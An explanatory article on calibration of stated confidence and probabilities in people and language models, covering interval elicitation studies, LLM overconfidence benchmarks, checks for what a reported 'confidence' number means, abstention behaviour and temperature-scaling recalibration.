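The questioner can also fix the probability and ask for the range. A person's 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time, but people usually make them too narrow. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tested an alternative in which all the possible values were divided into ranges and people gave each range a probability, with the probabilities summing to 100%.

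A program then built a 90% interval from these probabilities. It started with the most probable range and added neighboring ranges until the total reached 90%, including part of a range where necessary. If someone gave 50% to 60–69°F, 20% to each neighboring range and 5% to the next range out on each side, the interval would run from 50°F to 79°F.

| Quantity | Stated 90% intervals containing the truth | Intervals built from probabilities containing the truth | Average width, stated and built |
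|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 73.8% | 88.3% | 23.6°F and 31.8°F |
| High temperature in Washington in a month | 29.2% | 73.9% | – |
| Year when a US president was first elected | 54.3% | 76.9% | 18.2 and 36.3 years |

The midpoints of the intervals were no closer to the truth with the new method, so the improvement did not come from better guesses. Width alone doesn't explain it either, because when people in the Pittsburgh experiment gave separate lower and upper limits, their intervals were slightly wider (33.2°F) but contained the truth only 73.8% of the time. The temperature results rest on few outcomes, since everyone in an experiment was forecasting similar weather. The election-year test is stronger evidence because it had 16 different answers and 334 participants.

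*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) argues that the wider intervals may not reflect lower confidence, because people shown a list of ranges may feel they should put some probability on each, even those they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one experiment, American football fans guessed how many points a team would score, and some then gave probabilities for eight ranges of scores. Finally, all the fans said how likely their guess was to be within five points of the actual score.

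On average the fans said 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the guesses were that close. Fans who filled in the ranges first gave probabilities 4.3 percentage points higher than those who went straight to the final question. An experiment on other people's preferences found increases of 4.2 and 4.6 points, depending on whether the guess came before or after the distribution. Across ten studies, giving a distribution sometimes had no effect but usually raised confidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Yet in most of the studies that compared intervals, those built from distributions were wider than stated ones. There is therefore good evidence that the method improves people's intervals, but not that it makes them less sure of their guesses.

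### Do models show the same benefit?

Language models have the same problem with stated intervals that people do. However, a limited search found no study that asked a model for both an interval and a probability for every range on the same quantities, so the benefit people get from the second format has apparently not been reproduced in models.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search older news articles first. Intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, which came last. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. All the models did give wider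 intervals where their estimates were less accurate.

The closest parallel to the human experiments is in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025). Models taking its test, FermiEval, estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10¹³). Across several small models, stated 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also built intervals from the token probabilities of possible exponents. They kept the most probable exponents until their total probability reached the requested level, then used the lowest and highest of these as the ends of the interval.

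| Requested level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The interval score, for which lower is better, penalizes both width and misses:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

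Here α is one minus the requested level. If a 90% interval runs from 10³ to 10⁶ and the answer is 10⁸, the score is 3 + 20 × 2 = 43. At 99%, the same interval and answer would score 403. The token probabilities improved coverage at every level, but at 90% the score got worse because the wider intervals added more to it than the extra coverage removed.

This resembles the human result, with each power of ten serving as one range. But the probabilities came from GPT-4o mini's tokens and not from its written answer, so the comparison changes how confidence was measured as well as the format. The prompt for stated intervals also allowed brief reasoning, while the prompt for the token method required only a whole number.

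The intervals contained the true answer about as often at the 90% level as at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its full distribution on each attempt. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval within it covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, and a 90% interval covers about 59%. The observed coverage roughly fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that writes much the same interval whatever level the prompt requests.

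A model can give a full probability distribution for a quantity, but that distribution may be poor. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six models choose a type of distribution and its parameters for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular set of health conditions. They compared each distribution with an estimate based on five random observations from the data, using a score that penalizes both a misplaced center and an unsuitable spread. The models did better in only one of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and by just 1%. Their distributions still contained useful information. Combining those from OpenAI's o4-mini with the five observations gave a result closer to the truth than the observations alone about 70% of the time.

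A direct test on models would also need the check that Hu and Simmons used, because prompts that list every range could lead a model to put a little probability on each. That would widen its intervals even if it remained just as sure of its best guess. Asking afterwards for the chance that the guess is within a fixed distance of the truth, as LifeEval does, would show whether the model had become less sure of it.

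## How can a user find out what a reported number means, and correct it?

A user can usually work out what a "confidence" number means with a few simple checks, most of which don't require knowing the right answers. Making the number more accurate takes labeled examples, and should wait until its meaning is clear.

### Checks that need no right answers

A user can start by reading the exact prompt or the field's documentation. For example, *General Decision Models* (2026) includes a prompt about a hidden ticket, in which the model must give the probability that each option is "the drawn ticket's label" and include every option, even at 0. The model must also give a "confidence", but the instructions specify only that it ranges from 0 to 1. A reader therefore knows what the probabilities refer to but has to guess what the confidence means.

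Even a stated definition doesn't show that the model followed it, and GPT-5.2-XHigh mostly ignored the one in the KalshiBench prompt.

A user can test what a model's number means by asking about a statement and then about its negation. The two numbers should sum to 1 if each is the probability that the statement is true, but they should be equal if each is the model's confidence in its answer, with the answer switching between "yes" and "no". The test can't distinguish these meanings when both numbers are near 0.5, and a model that always writes 0.5 passes it.

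Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was right. For each label, they asked whether it was right and whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of event probabilities.

| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
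|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes/no question | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first-token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions, so a failed check may reflect the readout more than the model's judgment. The average sum can also mislead, because sums above and below 1 cancel out. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities for statements and their reversals sum to 1.01 on average. Qwen's written probabilities have the same average sum, but they typically miss 1 by nearly twice as much. Jev's sums were furthest from 1 where it was unsure (off by 0.142, compared with 0.018 for its most confident answers), so a useful check includes some doubtful questions.

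If a list of options covers every possibility and only one can be true, the probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's Choice probabilities always do because the interface forces them to, so this check doesn't measure their quality. When Li and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each of the three labels, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. The yes/no and Choice probabilities for the same label also differed by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 did not eliminate the difference. A cutoff chosen for one question type may not suit the other.

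The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 when several options can be true together. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) includes a task with 28 emotions, of which one or two usually apply to a text. The probabilities there should add up to the average number of emotions that apply. Jev answered "yes" too readily because it answers each question independently of the others.

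### Questions with known odds

For K equally likely outcomes, each probability should be 1/K, and a confidence field rescaled from the largest probability should be 0. *Bongard* (2026), which introduces a decision model of that name, uses 18 such questions. For a coin flip, Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80 and Bongard gave it 0.500. Four chat models answered "heads" 40 times out of 40, but this isn't a similar failure because they gave no probability and "heads" is as likely to be right as "tails".

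In another test Islam describes, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. With a Choice question, it picked face 1 every time, gave it an average probability of 82.9% and was right on 19.0% of the rolls. These figures match the newsletter headline "83% Confidence, 19% Accuracy", so the headline very probably refers to this test. If so, the 83% was a probability, not the value of the confidence field, and Jev was badly miscalibrated on that question. Any guess has a one-in-six chance of being right, so the 19% reflects the luck of the rolls.

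The problem seems to be mostly with Choice questions. *Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) compared Jev's answers with known probabilities, using an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match. Yes/no questions averaged 0.918 and Score questions 0.886. Choice questions did worse, and their probabilities tended to be very high when the true chance was 0.5 or more. A Choice probability may partly reflect how clearly an option is the best pick, as a token probability can. Passing a coin test shows only that a model can handle odds stated in the question.

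### Comparison with outcomes

Users can test calibration only by comparing the reported numbers with known outcomes, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a calibrated model reports 0.8 for each of 100 answers, usually between 72% and 88% of them will be right.

The comparison should also be made separately for each task. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on decision models, one of which used several benchmarks to test whether Jev could detect alignment failures. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 when the benchmarks were pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. In the pooled figure, probabilities that were too high on one benchmark offset probabilities that were too low on another.

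### The checks applied to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a model, "Will it rain tomorrow? Answer yes or no, and give your confidence from 0 to 1," and it replies, "No, 0.9". (The replies in this example are invented.) The prompt doesn't specify what the confidence refers to, so the user can't tell from the prompt alone what 0.9 means.

In a new conversation, the user asks "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" and gets "Yes, 0.9", the same number as before. The probability of the event asked about would have changed from 0.1 to 0.9, so the number must be something else. It could be the model's confidence in its answer, but it could also be another quantity that stays the same when the question is reversed. Questions about a fair coin and a fair die can help the user tell these apart.

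| What the number stands for | "Will the coin land heads?" | "Will the die land on four?" | "Will the die land on anything but four?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event probability | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Answer confidence | 0.50 | 0.83, with "No" | 0.83, with "Yes" |
| Field rescaled from the larger of two probabilities | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence in the estimate | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Token probability of the answer word | No fixed value | Often near 1 | Often near 1 |

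If the model replies "No, 0.83" to the question about a four, the number is probably answer confidence. A reply of "No, 0.99" would be harder to interpret, because the number could be a token probability, confidence in the estimate, or overconfidence.

The user then asks three separate questions, whether there will be no rain, up to 5 mm, or more than 5 mm, and gets "Yes, 0.9", "No, 0.85" and "No, 0.95". These answers give the three events probabilities of 0.90, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 1.10 instead of 1, so the model leans slightly toward "yes". Finally, the user collects 100 replies with a confidence of 0.9 and finds that 78 were right. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall of 12 points, so the model is overconfident on these questions.

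### Does the number follow the meaning?

In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026), Xia and colleagues proposed three measures that need no right answers:

- Robustness is high if the confidence in an answer stays the same when the prompt changes in wording but not in meaning. It equals one minus the average standard deviation across prompts.
- Stability is high if differently worded answers with the same meaning, such as "ovary" and "the ovary", get the same confidence. It equals one minus the average standard deviation across those answers.
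- Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidences. It compares the average confidence gap between such answers with the average gap between equivalent ones.

They tested five methods on nine models and four sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o judging which answers meant the same thing. One method was a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer was right. The random baseline ignored the question.

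| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Trained classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
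| Random baseline | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

Written confidence was the least robust method and token probability was the least stable, though both easily beat the random baseline on those two measures. On sensitivity, written confidence, Platt scaling and the trained classifier all scored below the random baseline. In one example, GPT-4o wrote 0.90 for the correct answer, the ovary, and 0.95 for a wrong answer, the Fallopian tube.

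Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a constant confidence would have perfect robustness and stability and no sensitivity. Platt scaling squeezed the token probabilities into a narrower range, which made every difference smaller, including the useful ones. Its low sensitivity doesn't mean it lost the information needed to rank answers, and its AUROC was among the best. Sensitivity also ignores direction, so a method raises its score by giving a wrong answer much more confidence than a right one.

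Written confidence may be slightly more robust than reported. The prompt that asks for "certainty" is in a group meant to use a scale from 0 to 1, but its printed text asks for a number between 0 and 10.

### Do models act on their confidence?

If a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, a user can learn something from the number about the model's behavior as well as its accuracy. The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether models do this.

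*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers first measured each model's confidence with only these options, then added a fifth for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured by recalibrated token probabilities, was 77%. Written confidence also helped to predict when models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

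For the causal test, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was choosing, by adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. But the researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the push may have changed the model's willingness to answer as well as its confidence in the answer.

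Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × λ

which is positive only if c is above λ / (1 + λ). The cutoff is 0.50 when λ is 1, about 0.91 when λ is 10 and about 0.99 when λ is 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their written confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

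On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties (λ) of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.537 points after division by 1 + λ. A program that applied the cutoff to the model's written confidence would have raised this average to −0.087. All ten models would have gained, but they would still have scored below 0, the score for never answering, because their confidence was too high.

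The results are compatible because the studies tested different things. In the first, under fixed instructions, the models declined to answer more often when their confidence was lower. In the second, they did not become more cautious when the penalty for errors increased. A model can decline doubtful questions without calculating the cutoff that a new penalty implies. When researchers in the first study told the models the required confidence directly, the models did adjust.

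The prompts probably mattered too. The first study warned models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues asked for a "best answer" and did not tell models the cutoff. They also acknowledge that a model's written confidence may not match the internal signal that guides its decision. The first study left out a Llama model that declined only 4% of the questions, and Gemma needed a reworded prompt to follow a stated cutoff. A user who wants a model to abstain when its confidence is below 0.9 should have a program enforce that rule.

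### Recalibration with a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are generally too high or too low at the top. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. Jev's quick-start probabilities for "technical", "billing" and "sales" were 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001. At T = 2, the program takes their square roots (about 0.917, 0.399 and 0.032) and divides each by their sum, about 1.347, which gives about 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02.

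To choose the temperature T, the user tries different values on labeled examples, keeps the one with the lowest calibration error, and checks it on separate labeled examples. In the abstention study, calibrating GPT-4o's token probabilities required T = 4.1, which would turn a probability of 0.99 on a two-option question into about 0.75.

Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, so it can't correct a wrong answer. It also can't fix a misread number, because a 0.9 that should have been 0.1 stays above 0.5 at every temperature. The user therefore has to convert the reported number to an event probability before applying a temperature.

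### Can one model be calibrated for everyone?

Molas argues that no fixed model can be calibrated for every user, because it gives every user the same probability for the same input, even if the true frequency differs between them. For example, the message "You have won a prize" might be spam 10% of the time when a lottery company receives it and 95% of the time when a law firm does.

The argument is sound when the request leaves out relevant information, such as who received the message, but weaker when the request contains everything relevant. In the second case, a model that gave the true probability for every input would be calibrated on any mix of inputs, so a change of data exposes errors the model already had. Molas also cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of heads. Molas recognizes that this is a worse failure than miscalibration caused by a change of data, because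 the odds were in the prompt.

Islam ran the test for the company Verne on 1,232 banking messages from Banking77, a public dataset. Jev was right on 79.5% of the messages, but its average stated probability was 88.1%. The overconfidence was mainly in the middle of the scale, since answers with a stated probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time.

A single temperature fitted on 50 labeled messages cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) on other messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it on 400 labeled messages lowered the ECE only to 0.058. More labels can't improve a one-number correction much once that number is about right. Jev had given the correct category a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages, and a probability of 0 stays 0 at any temperature.

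Verne's trial supports Molas's advice to recalibrate on one's own data, but one company's test on one dataset can't show that calibration differs between users. Comparing it with another task gives better evidence. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to extract facts from Texas police reports of road crashes and checked the results against 2,416 human judgments. The probabilities in that task were not extreme enough and needed a temperature below 1, whereas Verne's overconfident answers needed one above 1. Recalibration reduced the error by a factor of 3.3.

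No single temperature would have suited both tasks. But the tasks differed in their questions and answer options as well as their data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause that Molas describes. A direct test would ask Jev the same question for two groups of users with different base rates.

### Two prompts that say what the number means

A prompt can prevent much of the confusion by naming what the number refers to, its range and what happens to outcomes that are not on the list. The two below are new wordings without a test behind them, so a user should still run the die questions on them. This one asks for an event probability:

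> Statement: "At least 1 mm of rain will fall at the city's main weather station tomorrow, from midnight to midnight local time."
>
> Give the probability that this statement is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The number refers to the statement, not to your own answer, so it should be below 0.5 if you think the statement is probably false. Any other outcome, including snow without rain, counts as false. Reply with the number only.

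This one asks for answer confidence:

> Question: What will the weather mostly be like in the city tomorrow: dry, rainy, snowy, or something else?
>
> Choose the answer you think is most likely. Then give the probability that it is correct, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly correct). The number may be below 0.5. The other answers share the remaining probability. Reply with your answer, a comma and the number.
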